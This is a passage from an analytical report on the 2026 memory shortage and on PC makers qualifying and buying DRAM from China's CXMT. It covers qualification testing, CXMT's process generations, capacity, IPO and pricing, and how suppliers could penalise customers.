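The third-quarter figures overstate the damage from the memory shortage. According to IDC, brands and shops had stocked up early in the year to get ahead of price increases, then had to sell those machines before ordering more. The economy was also getting worse. IDC's forecast of an 11.3 percent fall for the whole of 2026 is a better measure because it includes the months of stockpiling, though it still combines the effects of memory prices and the economy.

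A PC brand that approved CXMT's chips in mid-2026 was probably thinking at least as much about 2027 as about the notebooks it was building at the time. When Nikkei published its August report, shops had too many PCs and the brands were shipping fewer, which should have reduced their immediate need for chips. 蘇 also writes that memory makers were delivering the volumes they had agreed with PC makers for 2026. Yet TrendForce expected PC makers to keep buying actively in the fourth quarter because they feared tight supply in 2027. The DRAM available for PCs may shrink that year as memory makers move more capacity to servers.

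### When the shortage might ease

Forecasters expect prices to rise more slowly in 2027, but not to return to their old level. TrendForce forecast in November that DRAM prices would rise by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter, 3 to 8 percent in the second and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes. Together, these increases would leave prices at the end of 2027 between 8 and 31 percent above those at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of the year, which is compatible with TrendForce's forecast because its range for the second half includes no increase.

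Micron has predicted a longer shortage with each update. In December 2025 it expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026. By June it expected this to last beyond 2027, with a gradual improvement in 2028. On 30 September its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that both 2027 and 2028 would be much tighter than 2026 and that the company could not see when supply would catch up, according to 鲍. Micron knows its customers' plans better than outside analysts do, but it was also negotiating contracts for 2028 at the time, and customers who expect a long shortage are more likely to sign.

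The bleakest forecast came in October from unnamed industry sources cited by Han (2026) in the DIGITIMES article *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*. They expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for the next two to three quarters. Total output can hardly fall that far while Micron and its rivals are running their plants at full capacity. The figure makes more sense as the cut that some buyers outside the data centre business expect in their own deliveries.

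Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between price and availability. Prices can level off while memory is still scarce because some buyers can't pay more and drop out. Phone makers, for example, were already cutting production in 2026. Long-term contracts with price ceilings also limit average prices, and 蘇 notes that they were already holding back some sellers' server prices in the fourth quarter. A notebook maker's contract price could therefore hardly change in 2027 even as its memory allocation falls from the year before.

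## How a notebook maker approves a new memory supplier

A notebook maker that expects a smaller memory allocation in 2027 and wants to buy from CXMT has to start testing the company's chips before it runs short. Device makers use these tests, called qualification, to approve a supplier's chip for use in their products. The big notebook brands keep their procedures private, but smaller computer makers, chip companies and test laboratories have published enough to show the usual steps.

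### From data sheet to approval

Qualification starts with a review of the data sheet. congatec, a German maker of small computer boards for industrial equipment, checks a new module's data sheet against its own requirements and asks for samples only if the module meets them. This rules out memory with the wrong voltage, for example, before anyone spends money on testing.

The memory also has to meet the specifications of JEDEC, the industry body that publishes the DDR5 standard. The memory maker does most of the work of checking this. SK Hynix, for example, checks a design against the JEDEC standard before development begins, then tests samples itself and sends them to processor companies for further tests. Conformity tests can detect a chip that responds too slowly or handles a command wrongly, but they can't show that the chip will work in a particular notebook, because the copper lines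 between memory and processor differ between motherboards.

Timing on those lines is tight. At 5,600 million transfers per second, a common speed for DDR5 notebooks, each bit lasts about 179 picoseconds. A signal travels roughly 2.7 centimetres along a circuit board in that time, so a length difference of a few millimetres between two lines matters. Engineers therefore check the signals on the board itself for noise, reflections and late arrivals. They also vary two settings at once, such as voltage and timing, and mark on a grid which combinations work. DigiKey's *DRAM Module Testing and Reliability Monitoring* (2018) lists these grids, known as shmoo plots, among the tests for a new module. The plots show how close the normal settings are to failure, which a pass-or-fail result does not.

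When a notebook starts, its firmware (the built-in software that runs before the operating system) "trains" the memory. It tries a range of delays and voltages and picks a setting near the middle of those that return correct data. A new supplier's chips may work over a narrower range, and the notebook may then start only nine times out of ten. The board maker congatec looks for such faults by repeatedly restarting its boards, putting them to sleep and waking them, and running 13 automated test sequences.

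DRAM cells lose their charge faster when they are hot, so memory is also tested at different temperatures. congatec repeats its electrical tests for three to five days at temperatures from −10 to +70 °C. SolidRun, another board maker, trains the memory near room temperature and then checks for errors while the processor heats up to about 105 °C, according to its *List of SO-DIMM RAM modules tested with Ryzen V3000 CoM7*. This can reveal settings that work when the chip is cold but fail when it is hot. DigiKey describes a "4 Corners" test, which combines the extremes of voltage and temperature. Laboratories such as AVL add accelerated ageing and sudden temperature changes, which can reveal weak cells and solder joints that would otherwise fail after the sale.

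Processor makers run their own checks. Intel's *Platform Memory Validation* describes a voluntary programme in which approved laboratories test small samples of memory for JEDEC compliance and compatibility with Intel's processors. A pass shows that the chip and the processor can work together. Intel presents the results as a guideline that does not replace normal product qualification.

The memory maker and its customer may also test the memory together. *Enhancing customer outcomes with joint qualification testing* (Woodbury, 2025) describes how Micron and a customer agree on the tests and pass criteria in advance, then usually run the tests in the customer's product. The aim is to find faults before production, when fixing them costs much less than a recall.

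Before full production, the factory normally builds a small pilot batch on its ordinary line. A few good samples may not show variation between batches of chips, and soldering in volume can reveal bad joints missed on the prototypes. If the pilot goes well, the notebook maker adds the exact part number to the approved list for particular models.

### How long it takes

None of these documents gives a total time for approval. The longest single test with a published duration is congatec's, which takes three to five days, but the PC executive Nikkei quoted in February said the whole process takes about two quarters. TechRadar also reports that it takes months. Much of the difference is probably time spent waiting for samples, for a fix after a failed test, and for the pilot run. The engineers also have to repeat many of the tests on each model.

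HP has halved its qualification time, so if it also used to need two quarters, it now needs about one. A company can save time by running tests in parallel and assigning more engineers, but ageing tests are hard to shorten.

### Soldered memory and modules

A module is the easier way to bring in a new supplier. It plugs into a standard socket, and at start-up the firmware reads its speed, timings and layout from the same small chip that records its DRAM maker. The module maker has already done part of the testing. Kingston's *Reliable quality DRAM testing* describes tests on the chips, on the module design and on reference computers, followed by a test of every module in production. A notebook factory can switch between approved modules without altering the main board, and if a problem appears later, a technician can replace the module in minutes.

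Framework (2024), which sells repairable notebooks, publishes a list of memory modules it has validated. It tells customers that other modules that meet the specification should work too, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Soldered memory has no chip that describes it, as Purism's *A Recent Memory* explains, so the notebook maker puts the description in the firmware instead. Each new memory part may need a firmware change. coreboot, an open-source firmware project whose code Google uses in Chromebooks, has a tool that assigns identification numbers to the memory parts used on a board. At start-up, the board electrically signals the number for its memory, and the firmware loads the matching settings.

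CXMT has already been through this step on at least one notebook design. *mb/google/dedede/var/pirika*, a change to coreboot's code for one Chromebook, added a CXMT chip to a list that held two Samsung parts and one from SK Hynix. Peng, who wrote the change, worked for Pegatron, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and Google engineers approved it. The CXMT chip needed different settings from the other three parts, which shared one set. The change added five lines and removed two, and the only hardware test it records is that the board started normally with the new memory. Pegatron presumably did the heat and ageing tests separately.

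Approvals are also narrow, as this example shows. The chip was LPDDR4X, an older low-power type, so a notebook maker can learn little from it about CXMT's LPDDR5X.

Brands can prepare for a change of supplier by approving several from the start. In *UPSTREAM*, a similar change for another Chromebook, Chen listed five parts from Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung for the prototypes alone. Soldered memory doesn't tie a model to one supplier, but it makes mistakes expensive because a faulty chip usually means replacing the main board.

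### Keeping the chips out of one country

HP has not explained how it would keep CXMT's memory out of the United States. Manufacturers ordinarily use parts lists to keep a component out of a market. Each version of a notebook has its own list, so the brand can include CXMT's memory on the list for European machines and leave it off the American one. The two versions get different product numbers, even if they are advertised under the same name. The factory builds them in separate runs and records which serial numbers belong to each run. It often builds them separately anyway because keyboards and power plugs differ.

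Memory brands can divide their markets in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Gigabyte announces support for Chinese-made CXMT memory* shows a Corsair module with CXMT chips and describes it as exclusive to China.

These controls work up to the first sale. After that, a trader can buy notebooks in one country and sell them online in another, a multinational can order machines in Germany for staff who later move to Texas, and people can travel with their notebooks. Less obviously, if a brand keeps one worldwide stock of spare parts, an American customer could send in a notebook with Samsung memory for repair and get it back with a main board that carries CXMT's. The brand can prevent this by giving the boards different part numbers and restricting where it ships them, but its repair contractors have to follow these restrictions too.

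"Not for sale in the United States" therefore refers to where HP, Asus and Acer send new machines, and a few of the notebooks will probably still end up in the country.

### Whether a buyer can tell

Buyers can hardly ever tell who made a notebook's memory chips before they buy it. Notebook specifications give the amount and type of memory and perhaps its speed. Some lists of approved memory also name the chip maker, as GIGABYTE's *GB BER7 8840 AVL list*, for a small desktop PC, does for each module. Its Corsair entries include chips from Micron, SpecTek and SK Hynix, so a module's brand is a poor guide to who made its chips.

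After buying a notebook, an owner can read the record stored on its DDR5 module, where CXMT may appear as "CXSH", its code in JEDEC's system. The program used to read it has to show the maker of the DRAM as well as the maker of the module. The Linux command in coreboot's *Sandy Bridge Raminit*, for example, prints only one manufacturer code and a part number, which normally refer to the module.

Software can be even less reliable at identifying soldered memory. In Peng's Chromebook, the Samsung and SK Hynix parts share a settings file, so a program that reads only that file can't tell them apart. The markings on the chips also need decoding. An engineer who wrote to coreboot's mailing list in 2020 had a board whose circuit diagrams specified Samsung memory but whose chips came from Micron. The engineer could not match the codes printed on the chips to any part on Micron's website.

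### What motherboard makers have announced

GIGABYTE (2026) announced on 24 July that all its DDR5 motherboards supported memory with CXMT's 16-gigabit and 24-gigabit chips. Its boards for recent Intel processors needed no change. For its AMD boards, it released a firmware update, based on new start-up code from AMD, that lets the modules run at up to 8,200 million transfers per second. The previous limit was 6,800, according to TweakTown's *GIGABYTE adds CXMT DDR5 support to AM5 motherboards*, so AMD boards could evidently already run the memory, but more slowly.

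TechPowerUp relayed a Chinese report that MSI, another Taiwanese company, had earlier tuned the firmware of three Intel motherboards for CXMT's chips and reached 6,800 million transfers per second with four modules installed. Digital Citizen's *GIGABYTE Adds CXMT DDR5 Support Across Intel and AMD Motherboards* names Asus as a third company that supports CXMT's memory.

The announcements are good evidence that CXMT's DDR5 works with current Intel and AMD desktop processors, but weaker evidence about its reliability. According to Tom's Hardware, Gigabyte's proof of the top speed was a screenshot of two modules on one board, without the voltage. That speed is also far above what notebooks normally use. Asus makes notebooks as well as motherboards, so its engineers may have been able to reuse some of the work. But a notebook maker takes on more risk than a motherboard maker, because it pays for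 warranty repairs if the memory fails.

### What an approval is worth later

TechRadar argues that approval matters more than the few notebooks sold with CXMT memory so far, because it lets HP, Asus and Acer move orders to CXMT at much lower cost if supply loosens or US policy changes.

Approving a new supplier before a shortage can save money. Suppose a shortage stops a brand from building 50,000 notebooks a quarter, each of which would have earned it $50. If approval takes two quarters, having done it in advance saves $5 million. But the saving depends on the supplier having chips to sell, and Lee's sources said in July that CXMT's shipments were booked to the end of 2027.

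Approval is also not permanent, because it covers a particular chip in particular models, and both are replaced often. In a selling guide for server memory, Micron explains that chips from different process generations have different design identifiers, even when they do the same job. Customers who qualify their memory may need to test again when the identifier changes, while others can ignore it. Established suppliers go through this too. When Micron shipped samples of its 1-gamma memory, Intel put them through its server validation process despite the two companies' long relationship. CXMT's next generation of chips will need new tests, as will next year's notebooks.

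Repeating the work should still be easier than doing it the first time. DigiKey describes periodic re-tests that use only a subset of the original tests. Yoosung Lee, a product planner at SK Hynix, expects that validating the company's latest DDR5 chip will simplify validation of later products made with the same process. HP, Asus and Acer would also keep what they learned about CXMT's engineers, its documents and how it responds when a test fails.

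TechRadar is therefore right that a later move to CXMT will cost less, but the brands have to keep paying to test CXMT's new chips in their new models. If they stop, they will lose most of that saving within a few product generations.

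## What CXMT makes, how much it can spare, and at what price

An approval allows HP, Asus or Acer to order from CXMT, but CXMT doesn't have to accept the order. In theory, it has enough memory for roughly every PC sold in the world, but Chinese customers appear to take most of it. Foreign buyers that do get CXMT memory pay about what Samsung charges.

### Where the technology came from

CXMT started without its own DRAM design or patents. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes how it built on those of the bankrupt Qimonda. In 2015, a subsidiary of the Canadian patent company WiLAN bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications for about 30 million euros. The subsidiary licensed a large set of them to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT began mass production that year, according to China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026). CXMT's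 leaders have also claimed to hold 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

The main technology CXMT took over was the "buried wordline". Each DRAM cell has a transistor that connects its capacitor to the rest of the chip, and the wordline is the wire that switches on a row of these transistors. Qimonda's engineers sank the wire into a trench in the silicon, which cuts the cell's area by a quarter and makes its charge leak more slowly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron use the same arrangement.

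CXMT also hired people who knew how to turn such a design into a product. Karl-Heinz Kuesters had spent 24 years at Siemens, Infineon and Qimonda, and Ping Er-xuan, the public face of CXMT's technology plans, had worked at Micron.

Some of CXMT's recruits came from South Korea, where prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. Wang and colleagues mention the charges but no verdicts. Even a conviction would not show how much CXMT's current process depends on Samsung's, because CXMT started from a licensed design and has since developed it through several generations.

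### Who owns it

Hefei's state investment funds paid 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan cost of the project's first phase. They stayed invested through nearly a decade of losses. At the end of 2025, after its first profitable year, CXMT still had accumulated losses of about 36.7 billion yuan.

Before the 2026 share listing, the largest shareholder was a Hefei partnership called Qinghui Jidian, with 21.67 percent. Wang and colleagues estimate that city, provincial and national funds together still hold well over 30 percent. Among the private owners, the internet group Alibaba has nearly 4 percent and Zhu's earlier company, GigaDevice, has 1.8 percent. Alibaba is also a major customer.

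CXMT declares that it has no controlling shareholder. Wang and colleagues suspect that it arranged its ownership this way partly to reassure foreign investors and export control officials.

### DDR5, LPDDR5X and LPDDR6

Conventional DRAM brought in about 99 percent of CXMT's revenue in 2025. The company makes DDR5 and LPDDR5X, as well as the older DDR4 and LPDDR4X.

On 29 August 2026 CXMT announced mass production of LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5X. According to China Daily, the chip transfers up to 12,800 megabits per second and comes in capacities of up to 16 gigabytes. Xiaomi chose it for a folding phone. CXMT is therefore among the first companies to sell the new standard, which mainly governs how memory communicates with a processor. A chip's cost depends far more on the manufacturing process, where CXMT is further behind.

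Memory makers label their recent process generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. Micron's newest process, 1-gamma, belongs to the 1c generation. CXMT's fourth-generation process, G4, corresponds to 1z, three generations behind. Wang and colleagues expected G4 to supply most of CXMT's output in 2026.

### The fifth-generation process

CXMT announced mass production on its next process, G5, on 20 September. TechNode's *CXMT announces mass production of fifth-generation DRAM platform* (2026) gives the half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring strips of cells, as 11.95 nanometres. CXMT said G5 produces at least 50 percent more chips per wafer than G4. The first products are two 24-gigabit LPDDR5X chips.

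CXMT said G5 could rival the most advanced processes in mass production, according to TechSpot's *China's CXMT just entered mass production of memory chips*. TechSpot wrote that G5 might put the company "on par" with Samsung.

Independent analysts had placed CXMT lower. In June, Wang and colleagues classed G5 as equivalent to 1a, which is two generations behind 1c. *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (Ang, 2026) quotes Rolf Bulk of the research firm Futurum, who also put CXMT two to three generations behind. The September announcement came after both judgements but doesn't clearly overturn them. CXMT published the dimensions of its cells and a comparison with its own previous process. To support the claim of parity, it would need to compare G5 with Samsung's latest process on bits per square millimetre and the share of chips that work.

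CXMT's figure of 50 percent more chips per wafer probably compares chips of equal capacity, which would mean about 50 percent more bits per wafer. TechSpot reports that each new chip holds 50 percent more than its predecessor. If a wafer also produced 50 percent more of these larger chips, it would hold 2.25 times as many bits, an implausible gain for one generation.

US-led export restrictions make further progress harder because CXMT can't buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the big three can use to draw their finest patterns. It relies instead on quadruple patterning, in which the factory turns each line it draws into four through repeated coating and etching. Micron made its 1a memory without EUV, so the method can work, but every added step costs money and may introduce defects.

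Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, normally reaches 85 to 90 percent on a mature 1z process. Wang and colleagues suspect that CXMT's yield on G4 is still below that, partly because its profit margins were low in 2024 and 2025. Those margins are indirect evidence, since the cost of new plants also lowered them. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT spends over 30 percent more than the big three to make each bit of DDR5. Bulk estimates 20 to 30 percent more.

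### Capacity

CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Wang and colleagues' forecast of its capacity at the end of 2026 nearly matches Citrini Research's, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*.

| Maker | End of 2026, Wang and colleagues | End of 2026, Citrini | 2030, Citrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720,000 | 720,000 | 1,140,000–1,450,000 |
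| SK Hynix | 595,000 | 590,000 | 1,180,000 |
| Micron | 385,000 | 375,000 | No figure |
| CXMT | 350,000 | 350,000 | 950,000 |

Wafer counts overstate CXMT's share of DRAM output. Wang and colleagues estimate that it shipped 9 percent of the world's DRAM bits in 2025, but put its share of wafer capacity at 13 percent in one passage and 11 percent in another. Its average wafer therefore produced roughly 20 to 30 percent fewer bits than the industry average. The gap must be wider for DDR5 alone, because the industry average includes HBM wafers, which yield few bits.

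CXMT plans to expand in Hefei, Beijing and Shanghai. Wang and colleagues expect it to reach 420,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 500,000 at the end of 2028. New lines typically need nine to twelve months to reach useful yields, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. Much of the equipment CXMT installed in 2026 will therefore not add many chips until 2027.

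Citrini's figure for 2030 is much less certain because it depends on the supply of immersion lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for these machines, and a proposed US law could keep them from some Chinese buyers. Citrini expects Chinese-made machines to remove this constraint after 2028, but Tom's Hardware doubts that they will contribute much to DRAM output before the early 2030s. The later date seems the safer assumption for equipment this complex.

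### The July 2026 listing

CXMT sought to raise 29.5 billion yuan on the Shanghai exchange, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026), and raised nearly twice that. Reuters put the proceeds at 57.92 billion yuan, or 66.61 billion if the company used its full option to issue extra shares. Caixin's *Chipmaker CXMT Surges Over 470% in Debut* (2026) gives 57.6 billion, perhaps net of fees. Fortune (2026) reports at least $8.6 billion, about the same amount.

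Ngui and Shen (2026) reported in *Chipmaker CXMT vaults to top of China’s valuation with 466% surge* that the shares rose from 8.66 to 49 yuan, or 466 percent, on 27 July, the first day of trading. Caixin reported a higher percentage in an article published around noon, before the market closed. Only 6.73 percent of CXMT's shares were free to trade, so trading in a small fraction of the shares determined the valuation of the whole company.

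In its prospectus, CXMT assigned 20.5 billion yuan to upgrading production lines and DRAM technology and 9 billion yuan to research. The prospectus included no HBM project, which favours notebook makers a little because the money goes towards the kinds of memory they use.

CXMT's listing will not bring chips to HP, Asus and Acer soon, because CXMT was no longer short of money. It earned 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than it raised from investors, according to China Daily's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026).

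### Why the market shares differ

Published figures for CXMT's share of the DRAM market range from 4 to 13 percent. They cover different periods, and some measure revenue while others measure bits or wafers. The table includes an estimate by the research firm Yole Group, reported in KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*.

| CXMT's share | Period | Measure | Source |
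|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Second quarter of 2025 | Probably revenue | Yicai |
| 9% | 2025 | Bits shipped | Wang and colleagues |
| 11% or 13% | 2025 | Wafer capacity | Wang and colleagues |
| 11.1% | Around early 2026 | Capacity | Yole, in KrASIA |
| 8% | First quarter of 2026 | Probably revenue | Yicai |
| 10% | Second quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Counterpoint, in China Daily |
| 9% | Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Counterpoint |

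A report that gives CXMT a 7 percent market share is probably using revenue from late 2025 or early 2026, between Yicai's two figures. The "more than 90 percent" quoted for the big three fits revenue in mid-2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38 percent, SK Hynix 25 percent and Micron 24 percent, for a total of about 87 percent.

CXMT's market share slipped from 10 to 9 percent in the third quarter even though its revenue grew by a little under a fifth, because the whole market grew by about a quarter, according to TrendForce.

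### Who gets the chips first

CXMT's prospectus lists Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance, Tencent, Lenovo, Xiaomi, Transsion, Honor, Oppo and vivo as key customers, according to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026). All are Chinese. CXMT sells mainly through distributors, so its accounts do not show how much memory each company gets.

The list leaves out Huawei, which may have priority over every company on it. TechRadar, citing Nikkei's August report, writes that CXMT gives priority to Huawei's AI plans and that buyers can't book its DRAM beyond the current quarter. Notebook makers plan models many months ahead, so they can hardly build a high-volume product around memory they can order at most three months in advance. This limit alone could explain why HP, Asus and Acer used the chips in so few machines.

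The booking limit seems to conflict with Lee's report in July that CXMT was fully booked through the end of 2027. Both can be true if Chinese customers hold the long-term commitments and foreign brands get what remains each quarter. If the PC brands' orders reach into 2027, as Lee's sources implied, one of the two accounts is wrong or describes requests that CXMT never confirmed.

Even large Chinese customers are short of memory. Analysts at Korea Investment & Securities wrote in June that Chinese production had shifted from LPDDR towards DDR, leaving domestic phone makers without enough memory (Zafar, 2026, *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse*). They thought Beijing might stop CXMT from selling to foreign companies if the shortage at home continued. But Nikkei's August report suggests that at least some chips were still reaching foreign brands. The shift towards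 DDR would help makers of notebooks that use DDR5 modules only if Chinese data centres did not buy the extra chips.

HBM will also take a growing share of CXMT's capacity. China wants its own supply for AI processors because US rules limit what the big three may sell there. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Subtracting these figures from their totals leaves 260,000 wafers a month for conventional DRAM in 2025, 320,000 in 2026, 365,000 in 2027 and 400,000 in 2028. The capacity added each year that could benefit notebook makers therefore falls from 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 45,000 in 2027 and 35,000 in 2028, although the move to G5 should raise the number of chips per wafer.

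HBM is a poor use of CXMT's wafers for now. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of its eight-layer HBM3 is usable after manufacturing and stacking. If the government wants more HBM before that yield improves, CXMT will have to give up a lot of ordinary memory to make it.

### From wafers to notebooks

Suppose a wafer yields 1,000 working 16-gigabit chips. A notebook with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of them, so one wafer supplies 125 notebooks and 1,000 wafers supply 125,000.

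At that rate, 40 wafers would provide enough memory for 5,000 laptops, in line with TechRadar's guess of a few thousand. Even 300,000 laptops, about one in a thousand of the PCs sold in a year, would need 2,400 wafers, less than 1 percent of what CXMT processes in a month.

The assumption of 1,000 chips per wafer is probably generous. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, or about $17.7 billion. If it sold its memory at 10 percent below the average price of $1.90 per gigabit, it shipped around 10.3 billion gigabits, or 3.4 billion a month. Spread over roughly 300,000 wafers a month, that is about 700 chips of 16 gigabits per wafer. This is a rough check, because neither the number of finished wafers nor CXMT's actual price is public. On this estimate, 1,000 wafers would supply enough memory for about 90,000 notebooks.

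By the same estimate, CXMT makes enough memory each year for about 320 million notebooks, more than the number of PCs sold worldwide. CXMT could therefore supply HP, Asus and Acer with far more memory than they reportedly bought, but it would have to divert chips meant for phones, servers or Chinese PCs.

### Why it is no bargain

One of Nikkei's sources said that CXMT's DRAM is "definitely no cheaper than the likes of Samsung", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Sellers of memory modules had said much the same in June at Computex, the computer trade show in Taipei (Mujtaba, 2026, *CXMT's 'Cheap' DDR5 Is a Myth, Memory Vendors Tell us at Computex*). A month later, new modules with CXMT's chips were selling for close to the price of modules with the big three's chips (Shilov, 2026, *Chinese CXMT DRAM doesn't look like the budget savior many were expecting*).

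Many PC builders had hoped that a Chinese competitor would bring prices down, according to Notebookcheck, and CXMT's past gave that hope some basis. In 2025 CXMT shipped 9 percent of the world's bits but took in only about 5 percent of the revenue, according to Wang and colleagues. The big three's HBM sales explain part of that gap, but CXMT's memory was evidently cheaper on average. Its average price then rose by 63, 68 and 57 percent in three successive quarters, more than quadrupling. By the first quarter of 2026 it was only 5 to 10 percent below the big three's.

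That remaining gap is consistent with Nikkei's source. An average price covers everything a company sells, and the big three sell more of the expensive memory for servers, so CXMT can charge the same as Samsung for the same notebook chip and still have a lower average.

In a shortage, a small supplier has little reason to offer the discounts it normally uses to win customers from larger rivals. CXMT already sells all it can make, so a 20 percent discount would have cost it about $3.5 billion in the third quarter without selling any more chips. Buyers whom Samsung turns away will pay Samsung's price or more elsewhere.

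CXMT's higher production costs don't affect the price buyers pay. Bulk expects most companies to keep the big three as their main suppliers because of those costs, but at early 2026 prices CXMT still had an operating margin of about 70 percent. Its costs will matter when prices fall, because it will start to lose money before its rivals do.

### Whether it can lower PC prices

Switching to CXMT saves a notebook maker little or nothing on each machine. If CXMT offered 10 percent off, the memory in a 16-gigabyte notebook would cost about $24 less, after rising by roughly $190 in three quarters. The notebook maker could easily keep that saving rather than lower its prices.

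CXMT's output affects PC prices indirectly, even when the chips stay in China. If Lenovo uses CXMT memory in a notebook, it doesn't need to compete with HP for Samsung's. Without CXMT, Chinese companies would be bidding for nearly another tenth of the world's DRAM. The Korean analysts overlook this effect when they argue that CXMT can't relieve the world market because it can't satisfy China.

But the extra supply is too small to end the shortage soon. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of bits to rise by only three percentage points between 2025 and 2027. Even with new plants at CXMT and other manufacturers, they expect DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and a low- to mid-teens percentage in 2027. Citrini forecasts a deficit even in 2030, with demand of 157.5 exabytes and supply of about 129, although forecasts that far ahead in this industry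 deserve little confidence.

CXMT could push prices down much further in the next glut. In 2023 its selling prices fell by 44 percent and it lost 16.3 billion yuan, yet it kept expanding because its state owners were willing to wait for profits. If they wait again, CXMT will keep adding memory to a market that already has too much, and notebook makers that have kept its chips approved can use its offers to bargain with Samsung.

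## Why PC makers are wary of offending Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron

A PC maker that points to CXMT when bargaining with Samsung takes a risk while memory is scarce, because Samsung can sell the same chips to someone else. In a glut, Samsung would have to make a better offer. According to Tom's Hardware, more than one of Nikkei's sources said in August that PC makers were buying little from CXMT partly to avoid upsetting Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

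### What Nikkei's sources said

An executive at one PC company said, "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment." According to TechRadar, the executive reasoned that buyers depended so heavily on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron that they had to stay low-key about using a fourth supplier.

*HP·ASUS, 노트북에 창신메모리 쓴다* (김, 2026) gives a different version of the remark in Korean, in which the executive says that PC makers find it hard to expand their use of CXMT openly in a seller's market. The Asia Business Daily likewise wrote that open use could complicate later dealings with the established suppliers. A company that feared only publicity could buy as much as CXMT would sell it, as long as the purchases stayed secret. The English wording is about quantity and is probably closer to the original, since Nikkei Asia publishes in English, but the executive may well have meant both quantity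 and openness.

Nikkei's article also contained a contrary account, in which PC makers that had secured extra processors were open to memory from any supplier. Processors had also been scarce since late 2025, as 김 notes. A company that has bought extra processors still needs memory to sell notebooks, so it has more reason than its competitors to risk annoying Samsung, and both accounts can be true of different companies.

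TechRadar concluded that the PC makers were cautious more because of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron than because of Washington. The reported facts don't support that ranking. Keeping the notebooks out of the United States is a response to American politics and does nothing to placate Samsung, which loses the same sale wherever the notebook is sold. The small quantities are consistent with fear of the three suppliers, but they would also have been small if CXMT had few chips to sell. In July, Lee's sources described PC brands rushing to order from CXMT, which customers afraid of offending their other suppliers would not do. In the autumn, Gerke reported in *Nur für den lokalen Markt* that CXMT was turning foreign customers away.

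PC makers probably do fear offending Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, but CXMT's short supply may have limited their purchases more. An executive might also prefer to tell a reporter that the company held back out of fear, rather than that it couldn't get more memory from CXMT.

### How a memory maker could penalise a customer

A memory maker could punish a customer without making an explicit threat. It could supply 85 percent of the memory that customer requested while supplying others with 95 percent. It could deliver in the last weeks of the quarter instead of the first, which can stop an assembly line even though the total is unchanged. It could ask for a price rise of 15 percent where others pay 10 percent, which would add about $12 to the cost of the memory in a 16-gigabyte notebook. Or it could refuse to sign contracts longer than one quarter, so the customer would have to renegotiate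 every time prices go up.

All of this also happens to customers who have done nothing wrong. TrendForce's *Memory Crunch Hits China* (2025) relays a report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr that, because of the shortage, a major Chinese phone brand lost 30 to 40 percent of the memory it had asked for. Buyers make punishment even harder to identify by asking for more than they need, a practice S&P Global described in February. A company that orders 120 units in the hope of getting 100 and receives 90 can hardly prove that its supplier has punished it.

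A supplier would first have to notice that a PC maker had bought CXMT memory. In February, Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* relayed another Nikkei report that each of the three was separately asking customers to disclose their own customers and order volumes. The stated aim was to stop hoarding, but a supplier could use those figures to notice that a brand was building more notebooks than its known memory supply allowed. It could also buy one of the notebooks and open it to see whose memory was inside.

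Long-term contracts limit how a supplier can penalize a PC maker. Samsung was expected to enter 2027 with about 80 percent of its planned memory output under such contracts, according to Li (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4 supply lock-in exposes limits of China's CXMT*. Samsung can't easily cut volumes it has promised, so a penalty would have to come out of the remaining 20 percent or wait until the contract came up for renewal. HP's agreements covered its needs until the end of October 2026, so in August it had more reason to worry about the following year's terms than about its current supply. A PC maker without a long-term contract is more exposed, because all its memory from Samsung comes from the uncommitted share.

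### Whether any of the three has done it

There is no public evidence that Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron has penalised a PC maker for buying from CXMT, or threatened to. The executive who spoke to Nikkei described a fear, not an actual incident. The lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think the three companies haven't done so, because penalties would be hard to see and a PC maker that suffered one would have good reason to keep quiet.

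Lenovo, which sells more PCs than any other company, was already using CXMT's memory when the other brands were only considering it. No report suggests that Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron have cut its supply in response. However, Lenovo is a very large customer, and its suppliers presumably expect a Chinese company to buy some Chinese memory. They might be less tolerant if HP did the same.

Apple went furthest in public, testing CXMT's chips and lobbying Washington for permission to use them. MacRumors' *Apple's Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026) reports that Apple wanted to push down Samsung's and SK Hynix's prices but ended up strengthening both companies. CXMT refused to quote a lower price for LPDDR5X, so Apple had no cheaper alternative to use as a threat. This account describes a failed bluff rather than retaliation by the suppliers. It is also third-hand, because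 Hsiao (2026), in *Apple's CXMT play reportedly backfires on DUV limits*, took it from the South Korean and Chinese trade press. Apple may simply have wanted more memory rather than leverage over prices.

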